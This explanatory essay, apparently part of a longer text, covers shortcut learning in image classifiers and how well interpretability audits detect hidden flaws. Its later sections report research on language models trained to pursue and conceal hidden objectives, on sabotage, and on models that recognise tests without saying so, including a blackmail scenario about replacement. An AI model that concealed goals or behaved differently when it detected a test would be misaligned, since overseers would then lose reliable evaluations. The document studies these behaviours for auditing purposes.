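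Now suppose the network needs at least 4 units to answer. It fails on ordinary photographs if either feature is missing, so it depends completely on both. It never answers on the conflict pictures, so its shape bias is undefined.

Which quantity matters depends on the conditions the model will be used in. Fog, blur and poor cameras remove texture from photographs, whereas real cats never have elephant skin, so suppression is closer to the problems a photo classifier will encounter. In the clinic, however, marker and lungs could really conflict every day, because a ward patient can have clear lungs. Suppose a classifier follows the marker when there is one and examines the lungs when there isn't. If the clinic covered the markers, it would find no loss of accuracy and might conclude that they don't matter, but swapping them would reveal that the classifier relies on them.

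### How the test changes the score

Shape bias also depends heavily on how the test pictures are made. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) describes a version of the cue-conflict pictures with the misleading texture only on the object, not in the background. Across 86 networks, shape bias was consistently higher on these pictures than on the originals. The increase was about as large as the one that training on stylised images produces on the originals.

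Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that shape bias, being a ratio, does not show how well a network recognises either feature. A network that identifies the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that identifies them in 80% and 20%. A network's score can therefore rise because it has become worse at recognising texture. Something like this may happen when developers compress a network by storing its weights less precisely. As Kim and colleagues compressed networks more heavily, shape bias on the original test rose while accuracy on ImageNet fell.

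They also asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in the original pictures. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, people scored 0.73 for shape and only 0.29 for texture. If people can't agree on what a texture is meant to show, a network's answer is hard to interpret.

Kim and colleagues built a replacement test with 6,000 clearer images that show shape and texture separately. A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 77% on the original test and 49% on the new one. This doesn't prove that the new figure is correct, because the two tests use different categories and scoring, and Kim and colleagues judged their test partly by whether its results matched what they expected from each training method.

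### Whether shape bias predicts robustness

The regulator's main reason for the rule would have been that networks handle distorted images better when they use shape. But training on stylised images both makes texture less useful and gives the network much more varied images to learn from.

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated these effects. They trained small networks on 20 ImageNet categories, using several kinds of altered image along with ordinary photographs. All the networks were about 87% accurate on ordinary photographs. The researchers then tested them on 100 conflict pictures and on photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and frost:

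| Training images | Conflict pictures classified by shape | Accuracy on corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs only | 11 | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 77.6% |
| Line drawings of the edges | 46 | 62.0% |
| Photographs blended with stylised edges | 22 | 79.0% |

The network trained on edges used shape more than the one trained on stylised photographs, but was less robust than the one trained only on ordinary photographs. The most robust network used shape fairly little. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles improves robustness and that shape bias is mostly a by-product. When they repeated the comparison with other architectures, the network trained on both edges and stylised photographs always used shape more, and was always less robust, than the one trained on stylised photographs without edges.

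Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training. They found that networks with more shape bias tended to be less accurate on ordinary photographs, and that shape bias had no general link to performance on harder images. Among networks trained without adversarial training (training on images altered to fool the network), however, those with more shape bias tended to be better at recognizing sketches and paintings.

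Comparing different architectures can give the opposite impression. Hermann and colleagues found that among 16 strong networks with different architectures, the more accurate ones had a higher shape bias. A regulator who looked only at that comparison would have thought the rule was working.

### Medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues applied their suppression method to five collections of images in each of three fields. Networks for everyday photographs depended most on local shape. Those for medical images tended to depend more on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images depended more on texture than the other two groups did. These differences make sense, because colour is important in stained tissue and skin lesions, and farmland and housing estates look like repeating patterns from above.

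These results show which features networks use, but those may not be the features they should use. Some of the medical networks also performed poorly. The one for retina images averaged only 44% accuracy across its categories, so it is weak evidence of what a good network would use. Still, a rule that favours shape has no obvious justification outside everyday photographs. Gavrikov and Keuper warn that it is unclear whether findings about shape bias apply to tasks such as detecting melanoma. The same doubt applies to detecting pneumonia, which often appears on an X-ray as a hazy patch with no definite outline.

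### What the rule would have done

Suppose the regulator had approved only networks with a shape bias above 50% on the original test. Gavrikov and Keuper's measurements show what would have happened to their 48 networks. Eight would have passed. The table shows three of those and four that would have failed:

| Training | Shape bias | Decision | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted photographs | Under attack |
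|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stylised images only | 81% | Approved | 60.2% | 39.8% | 12.3% |
| Strong adversarial training | 72% | Approved | 54.5% | 28.8% | 52.6% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix (varied alterations) | 52% | Approved | 75.8% | 59.5% | 40.4% |
| Mild adversarial training | 45% | Refused | 72.0% | 38.8% | 66.4% |
| PRIME (varied alterations) | 32% | Refused | 76.9% | 55.3% | 30.8% |
| Original ResNet-50 | 21% | Refused | 76.2% | 41.1% | 18.4% |
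| Updated standard training | 17% | Refused | 80.3% | 50.0% | 39.9% |

The last three columns show accuracy, with "under attack" meaning on photographs that an adversary has altered very slightly.

All eight approved networks were less accurate on ordinary photographs than the original ResNet-50, and six of them were also less accurate on corrupted ones. The rule would have rejected both the network that best withstood attack and the most accurate of the 48 networks, which also beat the original on corrupted photographs and under attack.

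The rule would have approved the network that did best on corrupted photographs, which counts in its favour, but that network passed by only two percentage points. If the regulator had set the level at 60%, five networks would have passed, all of them worse than the original on both ordinary and corrupted photographs.

The regulator could have added a second condition, such as at least 75% accuracy on ordinary photographs. Only the network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix meets both conditions, and it is a good choice. But the regulator could have selected it more directly by requiring a minimum score on corrupted photographs, which would also have admitted other networks that did well, such as the one trained with PRIME.

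Some decisions would also have depended on which test the regulator used. Five of the eight approved networks were trained adversarially, which raises shape bias on the original test but had no significant effect on shape preference in the test by Kim and colleagues. A standard ResNet-50 would have failed the original test but just passed the one by Kim and colleagues, at 51%.

The original measurement held up well. Later researchers used the same kind of pictures and found a shape bias of about 20% for the standard ResNet-50, close to the 22% that Geirhos and colleagues reported. The problem was the rule's further assumptions, chiefly that more use of shape would make a network more robust. This was a reasonable hypothesis in 2019, but nobody had yet tested it separately from the effect of more varied training images.

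The fifth line of the clinic's assurance case assumes much less. Nobody thinks a corner marker is a sign of pneumonia, and the clinic can use its own X-rays to test directly whether the classifier relies on one. A line requiring the classifier to use the shape of the shadows on the lungs would need much more evidence, because someone would first have to show that classifiers that use shape make fewer mistakes.

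## How well inspection detects wrong reasons

Suppose the clinic hires a specialist to look inside the seller's classifier for shortcuts that nobody has thought to test for, and the specialist finds none. How much this should reassure the clinic depends on how often the specialist's methods find shortcuts that exist. Like a medical test, an audit has a detection rate, which is the share of flawed models it flags, and a false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound models it flags.

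Say that 10% of classifiers like this one contain a serious shortcut, and that the audit detects 60% of those and raises false alarms on 10% of the others. For 1,000 classifiers, the results would be:

| | Serious shortcut | No serious shortcut | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Clean audit | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A clean audit lowers the chance of a serious shortcut from 10% to 40 in 850, or about 4.7%. An alarm raises it to 60 in 150, or 40%. In general, if p is the chance before the audit, d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate, then

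P(shortcut, given a clean audit) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − a)]

The chance that a model relies on a shortcut despite a clean audit depends heavily on p, the chance before the audit. If the seller took all its pneumonia images from one collection and all its healthy ones from another, as developers of early Covid models did, p might be 50%, and the same clean audit would leave a 31% chance of a shortcut. Even if p were 10%, an audit with this false-alarm rate would have to detect about 92% of shortcuts for a clean result to bring the chance below 1%.

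False alarms do less harm to the clinic than misses do. If the specialist suspects that the classifier responds to the sharpness of the image, the clinic can test this by sharpening and blurring some X-rays. If the audit misses a shortcut, the clinic has nothing to follow up. An audit with many false alarms can therefore still be worthwhile, provided it detects most real shortcuts and someone can test its findings.

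### Attribution maps

The saliency maps that DeGrave and colleagues used on their Covid models are also called attribution maps. The simplest kind uses gradients. If S(x) is the classifier's pneumonia score for an X-ray x, the value shown at pixel i is

|∂S/∂xᵢ|

which is how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter or darker. A computer can work this out for every pixel at once, with the same backward calculation that training uses.

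Gradients measure only the effect of tiny changes, so they can miss a shortcut. For example, a toy classifier could have two inputs, m for the ward marker and l for cloudy lungs, each running from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present), and a score of m + l, capped at 1. When both are fully present, a slight change to either leaves the score at 1, so both gradients are zero and the map is blank, even though the marker alone could produce the top score. Integrated gradients averages the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Both gradients are 1 until the score reaches its cap halfway along the path and 0 after that, so the marker and the lungs each get a value of ½.

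Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a check that any saliency-map method should pass. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and, separately, trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. Both changes destroy the relationship the network was supposed to learn, so the maps should change too. Maps of plain gradients did change, but some popular methods still produced much the same maps, which resembled outline drawings of the object. A radiologist might find a neat outline of the lungs convincing, even though the same method would produce it for a network that had learned nothing.

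A map that passes this check may still fail to reveal a shortcut. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on cues planted in the images, then tested whether explanations would expose a cue to someone who didn't know what to look for. The methods were largely ineffective, especially for cues with no definite place in the image, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps also sometimes pointed to a cue that the network did not use.

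A map that highlights the corner of the X-ray would be useful to the clinic, because nothing in the corner should matter. A map that highlights the lungs is harder to interpret, because it shows where the classifier responds but not whether it is responding to the shadows there or to the sharpness of the image.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and patching

Other methods work on a model's activations. To build a probe for the marker, an analyst runs several hundred X-rays with known marker styles through the classifier and records the activations h at one layer. The analyst then fits a list of weights w and a number b so that

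σ(w·h + b)

is close to 1 for ward markers and close to 0 for outpatient markers, where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe also works on new X-rays, the activations contain information about the marker.

A classifier may not use the information that a probe finds in it, as with the network that Hermann and colleagues probed for shape. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables.

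A probe also requires the analyst to name the feature in advance, which is no help with unsuspected shortcuts. Reading neurons one at a time doesn't solve this, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers developed the sparse autoencoder (SAE) to separate them. It works in four steps:

1. The analyst records the activations for a large number of inputs. Each recording h is a list of N numbers.
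2. A small network converts h into a longer list z of M numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then uses z to produce a reconstruction ĥ of the original.
3. Training adjusts this small network to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΣ|zⱼ|. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many entries of z at once, and λ sets the balance between them.
4. For each entry of z, called a feature, the analyst looks at the inputs that activate it most and gives it a label, such as "ward marker".

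If a feature with that label were active on most of the X-rays the classifier called pneumonia, it would raise a suspicion even if nobody had it beforehand.

In practice the features are less dependable than this suggests, partly because they depend on the data used to train the SAE. Lee and colleagues describe a feature for refusing requests that researchers found in conversations but that failed to carry over to ordinary web text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists further problems, including features that change with the random seed used in training.

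SAEs have also done poorly against simpler methods. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, built probes from SAE features and found no consistent advantage over ordinary probes, even in conditions they expected to favour SAEs. This comparison covers only properties already named and labelled, whereas the main attraction of SAEs is that they might find properties that no one has yet identified.

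Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information it contains. Suppose an X-ray scores 0.9 with a ward marker and 0.3 with an outpatient marker. The analyst reruns the outpatient version but replaces one group of activations with their values from the ward version. If the score rises to 0.75, that group carries (0.75 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3), or 75%, of the marker's effect.

Patching gives much better evidence than a probe, but the analyst's initial marker swap had already shown that the classifier depends on the marker. Patching adds where in the model that dependence lies. A developer who wants to remove the shortcut needs to know this, while a clinic deciding whether to buy the classifier mostly doesn't. Disabling parts of a model can also mislead. If two groups of activations carry the same information and either is enough to produce the output, disabling one has no effect, and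 the analyst may wrongly conclude that the disabled group plays no part.

### When several explanations fit

Lee and colleagues use translation into Spanish, where the word for "doctor" has a masculine and a feminine form, to illustrate a further difficulty. Suppose that in all the sentences an analyst has studied, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One neuron is active whenever the model chooses the masculine form. It could represent "doctor", in which case the model is stereotyping, or "man", in which case the model is using the gender given in the sentence. The analyst can't tell which from more sentences of the same kind, but could from one about a woman who is a doctor.

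*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) examines how often a network's behaviour has more than one valid explanation. Méloux and colleagues trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to search exhaustively for explanations. Many different circuits (parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour on their own) passed the usual tests, and a single circuit often had several valid interpretations. Large models may differ, but they are too big to check by exhaustive search.

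The clinic can tolerate some of this ambiguity. If none of the explanations that fit the evidence involve the marker, it doesn't matter which one is right. If one explanation involves the marker and another doesn't, the auditor should construct an X-ray for which the two predict different answers, and run the model on it.

### A model with a hidden objective

To measure a detection rate, researchers need models with known flaws, so they plant the flaws themselves. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the best-known examples. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's answers. The researchers trained a language model on invented documents saying that an Oxford study had found 52 odd preferences shared by all reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes.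 They then trained it to act on most of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

Four teams tried to identify the model's objective, and three succeeded. Those three had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only prompt the model. Between them, the successful teams used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. But because they had both the weights and the data, we can't tell from the contest how much the internal evidence contributed.

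A later paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), reports that automated auditors had previously succeeded with an SAE trained on the invented documents but failed with one trained on text that did not include them. The paper raises the possibility that the first SAE was in effect a complicated way to search the training data for incriminating passages.

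Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from a public one, Llama 3.3 70B. At first, an automated questioner easily got it to confess. After further training in concealment, it almost never did, even when the questioner had been given the secret. Marks and colleagues had also tried less direct prompts on their original model. It revealed something about the reward models' preferences in 1.2% of samples when asked to write the user's next message, and in 11.4% when asked to describe the assistant in the third person. Both methods essentially failed on the rebuilt model.

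Sheshadri and colleagues then tried a general-purpose SAE that had not been trained on the invented documents. One feature was active both on those documents and where the model followed the odd preferences, for example where it added needless decimal places or recommended a film. This is encouraging, since questioning had failed. But in the original Llama, the same feature responds mainly to scientific and technical text, including chemistry terms. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, and they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't.

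### Describing activations in words

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) resembles an SAE, except that it passes the activations through a written text instead of a list of mostly zeros. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and tries to recover h. Training rewards the verbaliser for texts that let the reconstructor get close. The researchers measure success by

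1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for a text that is no help. Their NLAs reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This procedure doesn't reward the verbaliser for writing accurate or even readable texts. To encourage readable texts, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by another model. The resulting texts still contain many false details. For example, the verbaliser described a passage about Korean historical records by naming a source that the passage didn't mention. Statements were right more often when they concerned the general theme rather than specifics, or when they recurred across neighbouring words, so the researchers recommend reading the texts for their themes.

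The method has helped researchers trace the cause of at least one natural flaw. Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The other language appeared in the NLA texts long before the answer began, as if the model had classed the user as a foreign speaker. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language. They searched for such examples and found them.

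Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a version of the model with the hidden objective. An automated auditor could talk to this model and use various combinations of other tools. The auditor succeeded if it established that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented flaws in reward models.

| Access to training data | Effect of adding an NLA | Effect of adding an SAE |
|---|---|---|
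| None | Auditor could now find the root cause | No reliable benefit |
| All training data | Higher success rate | No reliable benefit |
| Early training data only, which contained the invented documents | No benefit, because searching already worked well | No reliable benefit |

The top row is the best evidence here that an internal method can replace access to the training data. The bottom row shows that a simple search can be very effective when the auditor looks in the right place. Auditors with all the data did worse than those with only the early part because they tended to assume the problem came from later training and searched there.

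The NLA helped auditors connect the habits to a common cause, but did not significantly increase the number of habits they found. Its success also depended on which layer it was trained on. The output of an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned some of the habits but not reward models, so an auditor who chose that layer could have missed the objective.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Some models can detect when they are being tested. If a model behaves better because it detects a test, its test results are as misleading as those of a classifier that relies on markers. Developers mostly notice such detection when the model's output mentions it, but the output may not mention it.

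In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 had a chance to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it. It declined, and its written reasoning didn't mention a test. But an NLA text from the same response included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure this more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random points in each of the model's responses and had another model judge whether the NLA text at any of them referred to a test. The judge agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 texts. It flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the evaluated model never mentioned being tested.

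Nobody can check these results against what the model represented, so the researchers looked at whether the measure moved in the expected direction. It was higher on evaluations than in real use. It rose and fell when they pushed the activations towards or away from a direction associated with testing. When they rewrote prompts from eleven evaluations to sound more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

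The percentages are useful for comparing evaluations but not for estimating how often the model recognises a test. Across the blackmail evaluation, the model expressed awareness of being tested in more responses than the NLA measure flagged, apparently because 50 points were too few to cover a long response. The measurements also do not show that Opus 4.6 would have behaved differently if it had not recognised the tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a probe or a follow-up question might also detect this awareness, though a question works only if the model answers honestly.

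### Larger collections of planted flaws

Estimating a detection rate requires more than one model and more than one hidden objective. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations. They also trained the models not to admit to them. An automated auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the auditor's ten final guesses was right.

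| Tool, in addition to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the model's answer, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools can be used without understanding the model's internals. The five internal tools helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training in concealment, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. When models had stronger training in concealment, these tools lowered the rate by between three and four percentage points.

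An SAE did help in some cases. One model argued against regulating AI whenever a user brought up specific legislation. The auditor noticed this in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone and in 8 with an SAE, whose features pointed to regulation and criticism of government. With two of the tools in the table, however, the auditor noticed it in 15 attempts. For a model that cheated on programming tasks, the SAE found relevant features, but the auditors kept asking general questions and missed the behaviour.

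Averaged over all tools, success ranged from 51.3% on the easiest type of model to 22.2% on the hardest. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so it doesn't measure false alarms. If we assume a 10% false-alarm rate, as in the clinic's example, an audit with 58% detection that finds nothing lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to 4.9%. With 22% detection, the chance falls only to 8.8%, and an auditor who doesn't know the model's type can't tell which figure applies.

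In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) separated internal evidence from questioning more strictly. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using hidden rules based on one to four of the ten facts in each prompt. Some models were also trained to give the true rule when asked for their reasons, some were trained to give a false one, and others were not trained to explain themselves. An automated auditor saw ten decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and tried to work out the rule.

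When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they didn't, gradient-based attribution improved the auditor's accuracy on further decisions by 3 to 5 percentage points, while sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. This is probably because the gradients reflected which facts affected the decision, whereas the other tools mostly reflected which facts were in the prompt.

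Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any internal tool can add. Let Y be the model's decision on a new input X, D the decisions already seen, V the model's own explanation and W the tool's output. The largest possible gain in accuracy from having W is

√(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I measures how much W reveals about Y to someone who already has D, V and X. If the explanation already gives away the rule, I is zero and looking inside the model can't improve the prediction.

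Conversation alone can reveal many flaws in models that don't hide them. In Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, also included sound models, mixing two that had no sabotage training with three trained to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to conceal it. A researcher who read the transcripts from an automated auditor identified all five correctly. The auditor's own summary and average scores exposed only one of the saboteurs, because clear evidence in individual transcripts got lost among thousands of others.

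A perfect result on five models is weak evidence of how reliable inspection is. At 95% confidence, three detections out of three are compatible with a detection rate as low as 37%, and no false alarms on two models are compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%.

### From planted flaws to natural ones

All these rates come mainly from flaws that researchers planted, usually by briefly training the model on one narrow subject. Such training can leave obvious traces in the activations. For example, researchers trained a model to keep a word secret. An auditor can often find the word by listing the concepts active at the start of the model's answer and picking out those that appear nowhere in the conversation. A flaw that arises naturally may not stand out this way, because its cause may be an ordinary part of the input.

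In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested tools that inspect a model's internals on flaws that had arisen naturally. They had an automated investigator look for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and find its causes by editing the prompt. For example, the language model Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30, so the names had misled the model.

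They then showed another model, Claude Opus 4.8, the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Opus did no better with an SAE, an NLA or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations) than with the conversation alone. Other predictor models gave the same result. The tools' output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected the two. The NLA texts explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

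Karvonen and colleagues also re-examined four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a behaviour, including the answers in Russian. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. This weakens the claim that the people who used the NLA needed internal evidence to think of the cause, though it doesn't mean that the NLA was useless to them.

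The experiment covers only behaviour that an edit to the prompt can explain, and an auditor can investigate such behaviour by just making the edit. Internal tools would be most valuable where no clean edit exists, such as when a model is aware of being tested but doesn't say so. Karvonen and colleagues consider their result a bad sign for those cases, though not direct evidence about them.

Planted flaws can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that many of the models from Pando had lost some of their general ability to converse. They retrained 80 of them with a gentler method and tested the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words. The more general ability a model regained, the more the lens improved at helping an auditor recover the hidden rule. Across 19 other models with planted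 quirks, the lens's success had a correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge.

Wang and colleagues then planted flaws much closer to clinical concerns. Their models tended to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, recommend aggressive treatment for young patients and choose low doses for Asian patients. An automated auditor's success again depended on how the researchers had trained the model. A detection rate measured on planted flaws could therefore be too high or too low for natural ones, and nobody yet knows how to correct it.

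### What the clinic could ask of an auditor

None of these benchmarks covers pneumonia classifiers, but the clinic could ask the seller to build a small one. The seller would make 20 copies of the classifier and train ten of them to rely on cues that it doesn't disclose, such as a faint change in contrast. The auditor would then examine all 20 without knowing which were which. If the auditor picked out exactly the right ten, the clinic could be 95% confident that the detection rate for such cues was at least 74%, and equally confident that the false-alarm rate was at most 26%. Even at those rates, an audit that found no shortcut in the original classifier would lower a 10% chance of a shortcut to about 3.8%.

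The seller would have to choose cues that resemble those the classifier might have learned by itself, and retrain the copies lightly enough that inspectors couldn't identify them by signs of the retraining. If inspectors flagged one of the other ten copies, someone would need to check it before counting the flag as a false alarm, because those copies would also have inherited any shortcut the original had learned by itself.

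The clinic's assurance case could then state which methods the auditor used, which kinds of planted cue those methods detected and how often, and that they detected no shortcuts in the classifier itself. This claim is narrower than "the classifier has no shortcuts", but the evidence could support it.

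## Whether a known mechanism predicts behaviour on new inputs

Suppose the specialist can show that, on the seller's test images, the classifier reaches its answers by finding cloudy patches in the lungs. The clinic would like to conclude that the classifier will also work on its own X-rays. The argument would run:

1. On the tested X-rays, the classifier uses mechanism M (finding cloudy patches in the lungs).
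2. M gives the right answers on the clinic's X-rays.
3. The classifier will still use M on the clinic's X-rays.
4. So the classifier will give the right answers at the clinic.

The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3 alone. Radiologists can judge premise 2 without running the classifier, because it is about a method of diagnosis. Premise 3 is about what the classifier will do with images it has never processed, and the audit matters only as evidence for premise 3. That evidence can be weak, because the classifier might contain a second routine that responds to black borders, which the seller had cropped from every test image. The specialist's account of how the classifier processed the test images would then be correct, but the classifier could still fail on the clinic's uncropped images.

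If M is right on a share m of the clinic's X-rays, and the classifier uses M on a share q of them, then

accuracy ≥ m + q − 1

With m at 98% and q at 100%, the classifier is right at least 98% of the time. If q is 70%, that minimum falls to 68%. An audit of the seller's images doesn't measure q.

### Extrapolating from rats to people

Biologists have a similar problem when they learn how a substance causes cancer in rats and want to know whether it does the same in people. To extrapolate from rats to people, they need to know that the relevant mechanisms are alike in both. But if they knew the human mechanism that well, they wouldn't need to study rats. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), which Trott reviews in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* with research on language models in mind.

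He proposes comparing only the stages where the species are likely to differ, preferably late ones, because an earlier difference matters only if it affects later stages. His example is aflatoxin, a mould poison that causes cancer in rats but was not found to do so in mice. The body processes it in two phases, the first of which is similar in mice, rats and people. In the second, mice detoxify the poison very effectively, while rats and people do not. Rats are therefore the better guide to people, and researchers could work this out without deliberately giving anyone aflatoxin.

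Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, reply that this comparison relied on human studies, which made the rat study redundant. That seems too strong, since the human studies covered individual steps and the rat experiments showed that the steps end in cancer. Their other three objections are harder to answer:

- Knowledge of mechanisms is often incomplete. Doctors expected drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to prevent sudden deaths after heart attacks. In a trial with 1,827 patients, 4.5% of those taking either of two such drugs died of arrhythmia or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% of those taking a placebo.
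- A mechanism found in the laboratory may not have the same effect elsewhere. St John's wort activates enzymes that break down steroids in laboratory tests, but a clinical study found no fall in the steroid levels it measured.
- Mechanisms can behave paradoxically. Some epilepsy drugs can also cause seizures.

Howick and colleagues accept that mechanisms sometimes help. The drug benoxaprofen worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65, then killed some elderly patients. The liver breaks the drug down, and frail elderly people have reduced liver function, so doctors should have suspected the danger. Knowing the mechanism would have given them a reason to be cautious about new patients, which requires much less evidence than a reason to be confident.

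Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, argue that medicine needs both statistical and mechanistic evidence to establish that one thing causes another. Wilde and Parkkinen (2019), in *Extrapolation and the Russo–Williamson thesis*, argue that each kind makes up for a weakness in the other. A correlation may be due to a third factor, and evidence of a mechanism helps to rule this out. But a mechanism may make no difference overall, because the same cause can set off another mechanism that cancels it. Philosophers call this masking, and a correlation helps to rule it out.

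The International Agency for Research on Cancer classified processed meat as a cause of cancer from human studies alone, because the association was consistent across many populations. It also classified benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical in tobacco smoke, as a cause of cancer without sufficient studies of cancer in people, because the chemical caused cancer in many animal species and there were signs that the same mechanism operates in exposed humans. Wilde and Parkkinen defend the second decision as a reliable extrapolation from animals to humans based on the mechanism. If the same standards applied to classifiers, consistently good results from many different hospitals could be enough without an account of the mechanism, but good results from one hospital could not.

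Classifiers are also easier to study than people. An auditor can run one on an X-ray from the clinic and check whether it uses M, even before anyone knows the diagnosis. This partly escapes the circle, because the check requires an X-ray from the clinic but not the right answer.

### Forecasting a rule from familiar inputs

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried to forecast models' behaviour on a new kind of input by inspecting them only on the familiar kind. They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to say yes or no to strings of up to 40 brackets. Two rules fitted all the training data. The counting rule is to say yes if a string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening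 ones. If o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n, the rules are:

- Counting: o(n) = c(n)
- Nesting: o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j

The training strings satisfied either both rules or neither. The new strings satisfied only the counting rule, so a model's answers to them revealed which rule it followed. The last column below gives a third rule, which is to say yes whenever the string starts with an opening bracket:

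| String | Kind | Counting | Nesting | First symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | Familiar | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `((()` | Familiar | No | No | Yes |
| `))()` | Familiar | No | No | No |
| `())(` | New | Yes | No | Yes |
| `)()(` | New | Yes | No | No |

All 270 models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. On new strings, 66 models followed the counting rule perfectly, and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Most of the others were in between. This is another example of underspecification, but here the possible rules were known in advance.

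To predict which rule a model would follow, Li and colleagues examined its attention heads. These are components of a transformer that each assign a weight to every earlier position in the string, which determines how much that position contributes to the next step. The researchers looked at the weights at the end of the string, just before the model answered. Some heads weighted positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones either more or less heavily than the other positions. The researchers called a head hierarchical if it separated the two groups this way on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both. They expected models with a hierarchical head to follow the nesting rule.

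No one-layer model had a hierarchical head, and none learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head gave the nesting rule's answer for more than half of the new strings. But the forecast missed 32% of the models that mostly followed the nesting rule, because they had no such head.

Li and colleagues also tested forecasts on models they had set aside, measuring success by AUC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect ranking):

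| Forecast based on | Models with familiar training settings | Models with an unfamiliar combination of settings |
|---|---|---|
| A hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Simple statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

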